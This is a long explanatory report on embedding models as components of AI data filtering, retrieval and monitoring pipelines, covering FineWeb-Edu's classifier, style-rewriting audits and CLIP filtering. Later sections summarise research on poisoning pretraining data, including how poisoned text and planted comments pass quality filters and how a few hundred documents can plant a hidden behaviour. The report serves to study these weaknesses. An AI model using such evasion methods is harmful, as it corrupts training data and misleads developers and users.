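# Embedding models as unexamined components in AI training and oversight pipelines

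## What an embedding model is and where it sits in an AI system

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can compare two documents by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Many search engines and recommendation systems depend on this, as do many systems built around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. An embedding model may help choose the web pages a language model trains on, score its outputs during training, pick the documents it receives along with a user's question, and sort its conversations for a safety team.

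Most of these embedding models are small, and some are years old. Developers test a frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, at length before they release it. It is an open question whether the embedding models used alongside it get comparable testing, and the answer may differ between uses. When an error occurs, the vector may lack information that the task needs, or the fault may lie in the labels, the cut-off score or the small classifier that takes the vector as input. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the embedding model produces the vector.

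### From text to vector

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table inside the model holds one vector for each token in that vocabulary. The encoder, nearly always a transformer (the network design behind current language models), then processes the vectors together over several layers, so that "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. Finally, a step called pooling merges the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes this design, followed by training on pairs of texts, as the pattern for nearly all current models.

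Pooling can be a simple average of the token vectors. Suppose the encoder turns the three tokens of the search query "bridge opening date" into (2, 5), (4, 5) and (3, 2). The query's embedding is their average, (3, 4), though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Some models instead use the vector of a special token at the start of the text, which training has shaped to represent the whole text. Snowflake (2024), a data company, recommends the start token for its Arctic Embed models. Either method turns a five-word query and a long article into lists of the same length, and later components have no access to the information lost in pooling.

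Information can also disappear before the encoder runs. PyTorchKR's *NeuML, 파라미터 840개부터 시작하는 초소형 검색 임베딩 모델 Atto 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a test of Atto, a set of very small embedding models with an English-only vocabulary. Every Korean word turned into the same "unknown" marker, and three different Korean sentences received the same vector. No later classifier or threshold could have told them apart. The post also reports that one Atto model scored 0.607 on a test of scientific search when each text began with the label "query:" or "document:", as its makers intended, but 0.514 when the labels were missing, even though the software still ran.

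Embedding models differ from two other things with similar names. The first is the table of token vectors at the input of every language model, which engineers often call an "embedding layer". It is part of the language model and gives a token the same vector in every sentence. The second is the set of new vectors, called activations, that a language model produces at each layer as it runs. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out how the model arrives at its output. An embedding model has its own token table and activations, but the rest of the system normally receives only the pooled vector. Zhang and colleagues trace how developers moved from encoders such as Google's BERT to embedding models built out of large language models. Once a language model has been trained as an embedding model, it is a separate component that needs its own checks.

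### How training sets the distances

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lengths. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

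In an example with invented vectors, the query "bridge opening date" is at (3, 4) and a true sentence, "The bridge opened in 1932", is at (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. "Simmer the lentils for an hour", at (4, −3), has a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0 with the query, so its similarity is 0. A false sentence, "The bridge opened in 1952", at (8, 6), has a dot product of 48 with the query and a length of 10, so its similarity is 48/50, also 0.96. The true and false sentences get the same score because their vectors point in the same direction and cosine similarity ignores length. For the same reason, their similarity to each other is 1.

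Contrastive training determines where such sentences land. It pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is known as InfoNCE:

L = −log( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ] )

Here x is the starting text, y⁺ is its match, and each yᵢ⁻ is a non-match. The function s is usually cosine similarity, and τ, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss approaches zero when the match scores far above every non-match.

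In the bridge example, if τ is 0.1 and the lentil sentence is the only non-match, the loss is about 0.00007. Training then has almost nothing left to correct, even though the model cannot distinguish 1932 from 1952. If the false sentence replaces the lentil sentence, the fraction becomes one half and the loss rises to 0.69, about ten thousand times as large. Only then does training push the two years apart. What the model learns to distinguish therefore depends heavily on which non-matches the developers supply.

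The non-matches used to train embedding models are mostly documents on unrelated topics. Snowflake first trained Arctic Embed on about 400 million pairs of queries and documents, and took the non-matches for each query from the other pairs in the same batch. These documents are usually about something else, so topic alone is enough to rule them out. The second stage of training used a much smaller dataset of about a million triplets, each made of a query, a matching document and a deliberately difficult non-match. Snowflake calls the selection of these non-matches crucial to accuracy. But in search, a "difficult" non-match tends to mean a document that resembles the query without answering it. A document that gives a false answer could well count as a match.

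The matches are arguably the bigger part of the explanation. The common sources that Zhang and colleagues list include page titles with their body text, social media posts with comments, and forum questions with answers. A comment that calls a post nonsense still counts as a match for it. Two contradictory answers to a question both match it, so training moves both towards the question and therefore towards each other. This is the right behaviour for a search engine, because someone who searches for a false rumour should find the article that refutes it. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the similarity score as a sign that two texts agree.

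The formula allows developers to teach a model about disagreement, and some training sets include examples of it. The repository page for sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a very widely used embedding model, lists SNLI and MultiNLI among its training data. In these two sets, people marked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to a copy of the model's documentation posted by sox90 (*all-MiniLM-L6-v2*), the two sets together supply only 277,230 of the 1,170,060,424 training pairs, or about one in 4,200. That share is a rough guide to their influence, because developers can draw on some sets more often than others. Still, such a model's embeddings probably reflect topic far more reliably than agreement on the facts, and researchers have measured this weakness on negated sentences.

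### Four ways to use a vector

A classifier head is a small model, often a linear one, that takes the embedding as its input. A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score for, say, educational value or harmfulness. Training sets these weights using labelled examples that people provide, and often leaves the embedding model unchanged. If people label the examples by the wrong criterion, the head will learn that criterion, however good the embeddings are.

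A clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie close together, without needing labels. A person or a language model can then look at each group and name it. Somebody still has to decide how fine the groups should be, and an unusual item can end up in a large group that looks ordinary.

In nearest-neighbour search, a program ranks stored vectors by their similarity to a query and returns the top few. A retriever, the component that picks documents, memories or tools for a language model, usually works this way. If it is set to return five items, it returns five even when the store holds nothing useful.

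The remaining use is to compare a similarity score with a threshold and act on the result, for example by deleting a duplicate, granting a reward or raising an alarm. Choosing that threshold can be hard even when the scores rank items correctly. In Snowflake's demonstration of its largest Arctic Embed model, the question "what is snowflake?" scores 0.29 with its correct answer, and a question about tacos scores 0.39 with its own. The mismatched pairs score 0.19 and 0.25. The right answer ranks first for each question, but the lowest correct score is only about 0.04 above the highest mismatched score. A developer who assumed that related texts score above 0.5 would reject all four pairs.

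Real systems combine these operations. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built *AgentAuditor*, a tool that helps a language model judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. An embedding model, Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5, converts records of past agent behaviour into vectors, along with short descriptions of the scenario, risk and behaviour in each. Clustering then selects about one in ten records as representative, and the language model writes out the reasoning that leads to each one's known safety label. When a new record arrives, the tool finds the past records with the most similar content, reorders them by how well their descriptions match, and gives the best few to the language model as worked examples. The embedding model therefore determines which examples the language model sees before it reaches a verdict. Luo and colleagues report accuracy of up to 96.1% on R-Judge, an existing test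 set. They say they chose Nomic's model for its "strong balance of performance and efficiency".

### Size and adoption

Much of the appeal of embedding models is their efficiency, because a pipeline may have to score billions of pages. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model has about 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and turns each text into 384 numbers. Arctic Embed M has 110 million parameters and produces 768 numbers per text, according to Snowflake's page for the model. It accepts 512 tokens at a time, somewhat under 400 English words, and the sample code for the family cuts off anything longer. The largest open model released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, some 120,000 times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻. Newer embedding models also accept more than text.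 For example, the tags on Unsloth's *embeddinggemma-2-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of EmbeddingGemma 2, include images, audio and video.

Small models are downloaded the most. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, lists 260 million downloads over the previous 30 days for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 33 million for the large version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ranked first in a snapshot from 9 July 2026, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total for the top 3,000 models. Only one of the top ten was a text generator. Older models also stay near the top of the rankings. theCUBE Research, summarising a report by Hugging Face, puts all-MiniLM-L6-v2 at about 1.55 billion downloads over seven months, a period in which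 no model published in 2026 reached the top 25.

These download figures are only a rough measure of reach. A download, as Friedman explains, is a request for a file. Automated systems may repeat that request endlessly, and a model may never run after a download or may answer billions of requests after a single one. The count also doesn't separate an office search tool from a training pipeline. The largest Arctic Embed model had 158,379 downloads in a month, far fewer than all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but a company needs to download a filter only once to score an entire crawl of the web. The figures do suggest that many systems depend on the same models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads on the site, so a flaw in one of them could affect many systems at once.

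### One page, from crawl to answer

Suppose a local history society's website has a page that correctly gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, fetches the page for a company assembling training data. A quality filter then scores it. If the filter is a classifier head on an embedding model, the page's vector may determine whether the page is kept. If the model has a limit of 512 tokens, that decision may depend only on the opening paragraphs. The pipeline may check the page's photograph of the bridge separately, comparing CLIP's vector for the picture with its vector for the caption and dropping the pair if their similarity score is too low.

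Another site has copied the article and mistyped the year as 1952. Semantic deduplication removes documents whose embeddings are nearly the same, even when their wording differs. The embeddings of these two versions would probably be nearly the same, so one version would be removed. The similarity score doesn't indicate which version has the correct year.

A language model trains on the text that remains after filtering. Its developers later reward it for good answers, and some compute the reward by comparing the embedding of the model's answer with that of a reference answer. If the correct answer is "1932", the model may get nearly the same reward for answering "1952", because the two answers have similar embeddings.

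Months later, a user asks an AI agent when the bridge opened. A retriever embeds the question and returns the closest passages in its index. If the history society's page ranks sixth and the retriever returns only five, the agent never receives it. Developers already build search services for agents. *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) describes a search engine for research papers that agents can call directly. Rogge adds that it should be able to find an exact title, a task well suited to plain word matching. Our agent may save a note about the bridge, and embedding similarity may determine whether it retrieves the note the next time someone asks. If the agent then proposes to email a correction to the site with the wrong year, a similarity threshold may determine whether the email is sent. A monitor, a component that flags harmful inputs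 or outputs, may score the embedding of the whole exchange, and a clustering tool may determine whether a safety team reviews it by filing it in a group that the team opens or skips.

Many pipelines use other tools at each of these points. Filters can be hand-written rules or classifiers that output a decision directly, such as the small model for sorting web pages that davanstrien published in *ultrabert-380m-curation*. Deduplication often looks for long runs of shared words. Retrievers can match keywords, with or without embeddings, and a large language model can serve as a grader or monitor, though it costs more to run. The leading laboratories mostly do not disclose which of these tools they use, with which models or at what thresholds. The evidence comes largely from open datasets, academic prototypes and occasional company papers, and it is strongest for pipelines whose builders chose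 to describe them.

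## The small text encoder behind web-page quality filters

The best-documented quality filter built on an embedding model is the one used for FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024 for training language models. The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%, of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other developers have since reused the filter's classifier, its embedding model, or both, so one small encoder now helps select text for several training sets.

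### How FineWeb-Edu chose its pages

For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model, to score 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under their prompt, the model adds points one at a time, giving the first for some basic information on an educational topic, the third if the page is coherent and suitable for school use, and the fifth if it is outstanding teaching material. To keep high scores from going mainly to very technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, the team focused the prompt on teaching at primary and grade-school level.

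Running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of FineWeb would have been impractical. The team instead passed each scored page through Snowflake's Arctic Embed M and fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's score from the embedding. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and left the encoder unchanged. The filter rounds each prediction to a whole number and keeps pages that reach 3. Penedo and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 3 as the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and tests of common sense. Filtering all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 chip-hours.

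The reported F1 score on the remaining 50,000 pages is 82%. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving pages that the filter accepted. "Deserving" here means only that Llama scored the page 3 or higher. A copy of the classifier's documentation, posted as *Text Classification*, compares Llama's scores with the predicted scores for 46,867 pages. The filter rejects 1,660 (38%) of the 4,339 pages that Llama scored 3 or higher. Of the 3,513 pages it accepts, 834 (24%) had a lower score from Llama. These counts give an F1 of only 0.68 for the accepted pages and 0.97 for the rejected pages, which are far more numerous. The average of the two is about 0.83, so the published 82% is probably an average of this kind. Most of the wrongly accepted pages were near misses, as Llama had given 764 of the 834 a score of 2.

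The method became popular because it raised benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33% for the one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. Training on FineWeb-Edu brought MMLU accuracy to 33.6% after 38 billion tokens, while training on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, took about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

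Some of that gain may come from the match between filter and test, because a filter that selects school-level teaching material should help with school-level science questions. Results on other skills are less consistent. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a web dataset without an educational filter, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was 5.0 percentage points more accurate at 240 million parameters but 4.4 points less accurate at 1 billion.

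Hugging Face's team also checked the filter for side effects. They used a second embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to embed 50,000 pages from each dataset, then clustered the vectors by topic. Pages on education, history and politics took up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while the shares for business, law, entertainment, travel and real estate were smaller. The team then measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted text from various sources. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while those trained on FineWeb were better at predicting general web pages, Reddit and a collection of tweets in African American English. The team had therefore found that its filter shifts the data towards encyclopaedic and academic writing, but it had not tested whether a page could score higher through its style alone.

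### Several filters on one encoder

Later in 2024 NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, using a filter that combines three classifiers. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, reused most of Hugging Face's recipe for two of them. They had two other language models, Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, score the same 460,000 pages. They then fitted a linear regression to each set of scores, again on top of a frozen Arctic Embed M. NVIDIA's software documentation page *classifiers.fineweb_edu* also describes the Mixtral version as trained on the same text samples as FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The three embedding-based classifiers therefore differ mainly in which language model supplied the labels.

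Agreement among these classifiers is weak evidence that a page is good. If two pages have nearly the same vector, as the two versions of the bridge article probably do, each of the three classifiers will give them nearly the same score, whatever labels it was trained on. The classifiers were also trained on the same pages, so all three had few examples of any kind of writing that is rare in that sample.

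The labels can still matter when classifiers share an encoder. Su and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier labeled 8% of the text in a set of crawls as high quality, compared with 9% for the one trained on Mixtral's labels and 14% for the one trained on Nemotron's. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each selection. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks varied only from 58.0% to 59.0%, but accuracy on one test of common-sense questions varied from 46.9% to 54.0%.

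A different type of classifier produces a very different dataset. The third classifier in Nemotron-CC comes from DCLM, an open dataset built by an academic collaboration, and uses fastText, a much simpler program that works from the words in a page and has no transformer. Su and colleagues compared it with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on one snapshot of the web. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. This small overlap also suggests that "quality" has no settled meaning in this field.

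Later reuse can reduce that independence. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model, also ran DCLM's pages through FineWeb-Edu's classifier, keeping those that scored above 2.75 for the first stage of training and above 3.2 for the second. It used the same classifier to filter a set of synthetic textbooks. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model for phones, reports a new regression model on Arctic Embed M for German pages. A developer who mixes several of these datasets to spread the risk of a bad filter may be relying on the same encoder for most of them.

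Nemotron-CC also gave the classifier influence over other parts of the pipeline. Su and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu's scores to compare programs that extract text from web pages. By the same measure, they found that the usual hand-written filters, which remove pages with odd punctuation or heavy repetition, discarded 18.1% of the high-quality text. They therefore exempted pages with high classifier scores from those filters. This was reasonable, since it raised MMLU accuracy by 2 points in one comparison, but it also means that those filters can no longer remove a bad page that the classifier scores highly.

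### The Wikipedia-style audit

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether a page's score depends on how it is written. They had Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model had to keep every fact, add none, preserve names and dates, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two from NVIDIA.

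| Classifier | Model that supplied the labels | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly accepted at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama-3-70B | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still accepted about 1% of the rewritten pages. A customer's note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewriting replaced "I" with "the user" and added a heading. FineWeb-Edu's procedure would round that score up to 3 and accept the page. A blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell slightly to 4.15.

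The abstract states that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of pages, but the body of the paper gives 6% and reports "over 7%" for the Mixtral version. The abstract may use the Mixtral version's figure by mistake. Or one figure may be a share of all pages and the other a share of the pages initially rejected, which would be slightly higher. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 6% figure is safer because it appears beside the results for the other two classifiers.

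Six per cent is a large effect because the filter accepts only about 7.5% of pages in the sample from the classifier's documentation. If every website rewrote its pages this way, the filter would accept nearly twice as many.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test by subject, using only FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They used an NVIDIA classifier to sort pages into 26 domains and took 20,000 pages from each. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every domain. In books and literature, the lower quartile of the rewritten pages' scores came close to the median of the originals. The original pages' scores also differed considerably between domains, with science among the highest, so a single threshold removes much more of some subjects than of others.

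IBM's *GneissWeb* dataset (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) filters pages by readability, with a separate cut-off for each subject category. Pages on science, technology and medicine tend to score as hard to read, so a single cut-off would remove good pages along with bad ones. The readability formula adds the number of words to the number of very short words and divides by the number of sentences. The filter combines this test with others, including DCLM's classifier. It kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and models of 1.4 billion parameters trained on the result scored 2.73 points higher on average than models trained on FineWeb. The comparison covers the whole recipe, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of separate cut-offs.

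### Did the rewriting improve the pages?

The audit shows that style changes the score. Counting that as an error assumes that the rewritten page is no more useful than the original, and there are reasons to doubt this. Under the prompt that Llama followed, pages lose marks for an "incoherent writing style", and only pages with a clear and consistent style earn the fourth point. A classifier that copied Llama perfectly ought to give a tidier page a somewhat higher score.

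Rewriting can also make pages better training material. Su and colleagues had a smaller language model rewrite Nemotron-CC's low-quality pages in Wikipedia style, then trained 8-billion-parameter models with and without the change. The rewritten pages raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 54.0%, although MMLU fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. They did not check whether the rewritten text stayed true to the originals, and they suggest that errors introduced by the rewriting could explain the drops on some tests. If the aim is a better language model, part of the increase in the audit's scores may be deserved. The tea note's increase is harder to justify this way, because changing the note from first to third person doesn't make it teach a school pupil any more.

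The audit also doesn't show that Wikipedia's style in particular is responsible. When a large language model rewrites a page in any style, it tends to correct spelling, complete sentences and smooth out the prose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not include a comparison group of pages that the same model had rewritten in another style, such as a friendly letter, so the result could reflect a general preference for polished text.

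### Labels, head or encoder

The Warsaw researchers, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, traced much of the problem to the labels. They had master's students score 100 pages, three students per page, using the same instructions that Llama receives. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the model that labelled FineWeb-Edu's training pages. The researchers conclude that the labels are inflated and that the classifier's scores are inflated as a result.

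The way they chose the 100 pages weakens this conclusion. They started from pages whose classifier score had changed most after rewriting, so the sample contains the filter's most unstable cases. They then picked equal numbers of pages for each possible Llama score, although high scores are rare on the web. Pages that Llama scored 4 or 5 make up 2% of the sample in the classifier's documentation, but would be about a third of the students' sample. If Llama and the students are both right on average, with some random error, many of the pages Llama scored 5 will be ones it happened to overrate, and a second reader will usually score them lower. This effect alone could put the students' average below Llama's without any consistent bias in the labels. It may not explain the whole 0.77, but a random sample would have given a cleaner estimate.

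A low average from human readers is also weak evidence about style, because Llama could be scoring every page too high by the same amount, which would not explain why rewriting a page raises its score. A direct test would be to have Llama score both versions of each page. If its scores rose as much as the classifier's, the classifier would be copying Llama faithfully, and the cause would lie in the labels or the prompt. If they hardly changed, the cause would be the encoder or the regression on top of it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not run this test.

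Their table allows a partial comparison. All three classifiers use the same encoder, but the increase is 0.30 points with Llama's labels and 0.43 with Mixtral's, so the labels affect how strongly a classifier responds to style. All three respond in the same direction. They share the encoder, the training pages and a similar kind of scoring, and any of these could cause the part of the effect they have in common.

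Changing the encoder while keeping the labels would help to separate these causes. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) comes closest to this. It pairs classifiers based on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM with each of two multilingual encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT. Language models trained on the selected pages performed about equally well with either encoder, which is some evidence that the quirks of one encoder don't determine the results. But neither encoder was Arctic Embed M, and both could share a preference for style that benchmark scores don't show.

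More evidence about labels comes from a related kind of filter, which learns to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) built such filters from document embeddings and a simple linear classifier in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released in 2025 under another title. When the trusted set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions and model-written answers, the filter scored shorter documents higher, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages and the classifier used that difference. The preference disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier against ordinary pages of similar length, and it did not appear when they used a different trusted set. The embeddings had to contain some information about length for the classifier to use it, but they contained it in every version of the experiment,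 so the choice of examples caused the bias.

Nait Saada and colleagues also explain why such a filter can improve a language model without finding pages that resemble the trusted set. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / ( p_trusted(x) + p_web(x) )

where p_trusted(x) and p_web(x) stand for how common such a document is in the trusted set and on the web. Suppose one kind of document has a frequency of 0.02 in the trusted set and 0.01 on the web. Its score is 0.67. Another kind has a frequency of only 0.01 in the trusted set but 0.001 on the web, and scores 0.91. The second document is less typical of the trusted set and still ranks higher, because it is so unlike the rest of the web.

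Experiments with small language models fit this account. As Nait Saada and colleagues made the filter stricter, accuracy on science questions generally rose, but for most of the trusted sets, the models eventually became worse at predicting text from the trusted set itself. They also used a filter to build a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web pages selected using that set reached 53.8%. They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and that the scores track something close to similarity of style or subject. FineWeb-Edu's classifier copies numerical ratings instead of separating two sets, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but the conclusion about style agrees with the Warsaw audit.

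Together, these studies point more to the labels and training examples than to the encoder. This conclusion is provisional because nobody has repeated the rewriting test with different encoders and the same labels.

### False text gets through other filters too

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested quality filters on text that is well written and educational in tone but wrong. Its main source was Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners feed deliberately faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect AI training data. The researchers read 158 of the service's text documents and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken reasoning, in 69.6% of them.

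They then scored Poison Fountain's text with DCLM's classifier, the fastText program from Nemotron-CC. Its training examples of text to keep were instructions with answers and popular explanations on Reddit. It rated 42.6% of the poisoned text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. FastText represents words as vectors, but it trains them for the task instead of using a separate embedding model. Filters built on embedding models, like FineWeb-Edu's, are therefore not the only ones that miss false content.

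FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the poisoned text a mean score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. Both are far below the threshold of 3, so the means don't show that much of the poisoned text would enter FineWeb-Edu. Most of Poison Fountain's output also looks like technical documentation, and the classifiers may score that genre highly whether or not it is poisoned. The researchers did not publish classifier scores for genuine documentation, the natural comparison.

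The complete pipelines gave very different results from the classifiers alone. DCLM's full set of filters kept only 0.1% of the poisoned text, the general FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0%, and the older C4 pipeline kept 50.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that one hand-written rule accounted for 97.2% of the removals. It requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter, and technical documentation often fails it because it has many numbers and symbols. The FineWeb pipeline kept only 0.3% of genuine documentation, an even smaller share than it kept of the poisoned text. The rule removed the poisoned text by accident, and an attacker who wrote ordinary prose would avoid it. Nemotron-CC no longer applies this kind of rule to pages with high classifier scores.

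An attacker without a website can plant false claims in the comments under other people's articles, an attack studied in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Quality filters usually give one score to a whole page, so a short comment can pass because the article above it scores well. The researchers simulated the attack by replacing real comments in archived pages. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, and text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the affected pages that had passed the earlier filters, 47.1% passed the quality classifier of Dolma 3, an open dataset that also uses fastText. Over the whole process, an attempt on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of success.

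That rate per page is low, but commenting is easy to automate. Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and estimate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get that many through. They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models became more likely to favour that company. Later training on instructions and conversations weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in the one with 709 million.

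## CLIP as a filter for image and text training data

Image generators and image classifiers often train on web images paired with the text that came with them. The text filters described above score a page on its own, but a filter for these pairs also has to check that the text describes the image. Builders of large open datasets have mostly done this with CLIP, the OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space.

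### How CLIP scores a pair

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Final layers convert their outputs to vectors of the same length.

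CLIP was trained with the contrastive loss described earlier, on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each image's non-matches were the other 32,767 captions in the batch, and each caption's non-matches were the other 32,767 images.

A CLIP-score filter then needs only one rule, where f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder and t is the threshold:

keep the pair if cos( f(image), g(text) ) > t

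The text paired with each image is usually alt-text, a description in a page's code that a browser can show when the image does not load. Many sites leave it blank or fill it with search keywords, so there is a lot to filter out. A photograph of a bridge with the caption "stone bridge over a river" would probably pass, and the same photograph with "IMG_0042" would probably fail. The filter checks only how similar the image and caption are, so it offers little protection against a wrong date. It also offers little protection against a caption that denies what the picture shows, because CLIP handles negation poorly.

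LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open datasets, made the method popular. For *LAION-400M* (2021), Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. For *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text and used a multilingual version of CLIP with a threshold of 0.26 for other languages. These cuts removed about 90% of 50 billion images. The English part of the remaining data, LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion pairs.

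*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set the CLIP score threshold by experiment. In this benchmark, researchers choose training data from a fixed pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs, train a CLIP model on the chosen data with standard code, and test the model on 38 tasks. Keeping roughly the top-scoring 30% of pairs worked best. The cutoff was 0.243 with a large version of CLIP and 0.281 with a smaller one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

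The filter improves the models. On the largest pool, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, rose from 72.3% without filtering to 76.4% with the 30% rule. DataComp-1B, the dataset Gadre and colleagues released, adds a second filter that groups images by their CLIP embeddings and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. Accuracy with both filters was 79.2%, but part of the gain on ImageNet comes from selecting images that resemble the test. The average over all 38 tasks rose less, from 62.1% to 65.0% with the 30% rule and 66.3% with both filters.

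OpenAI had not offered CLIP for filtering training data. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP puts "any deployed use case of the model" out of scope, commercial or not. It also advises limiting use to English and warns that CLIP's training data skews towards richer countries and younger, male internet users. Filtering a research dataset is arguably not deployment, and LAION's team recommended LAION-5B only for academic research. However, Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on parts of it.

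### The 2024 audit

In *Who's in and who's out*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large audit of what a CLIP filter removes. They applied DataComp's 30% rule to its smallest pool, which reduced 12.8 million pairs to 3.84 million, and compared pass rates, the share of each kind of pair that the filter kept.

The researchers began with captions that mention an identity. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. The researchers excluded "black" and "white" because those words mostly described clothes.

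For the images, they ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on a random 100,000 and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images that Rekognition labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. Among people under 20, however, images labelled female were both more common and more likely to pass. The pattern reversed at older ages.

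Pass rates differed most by language. English made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 captions and had the highest pass rate, 48%, followed by Spanish, Dutch and French. Since the filter keeps 30% of pairs overall, only about 20% of the non-English captions can have passed, and the English share must have risen to about 57%. The country-code web domains with the highest pass rates were mainly Western, and those with the lowest were mainly non-Western.

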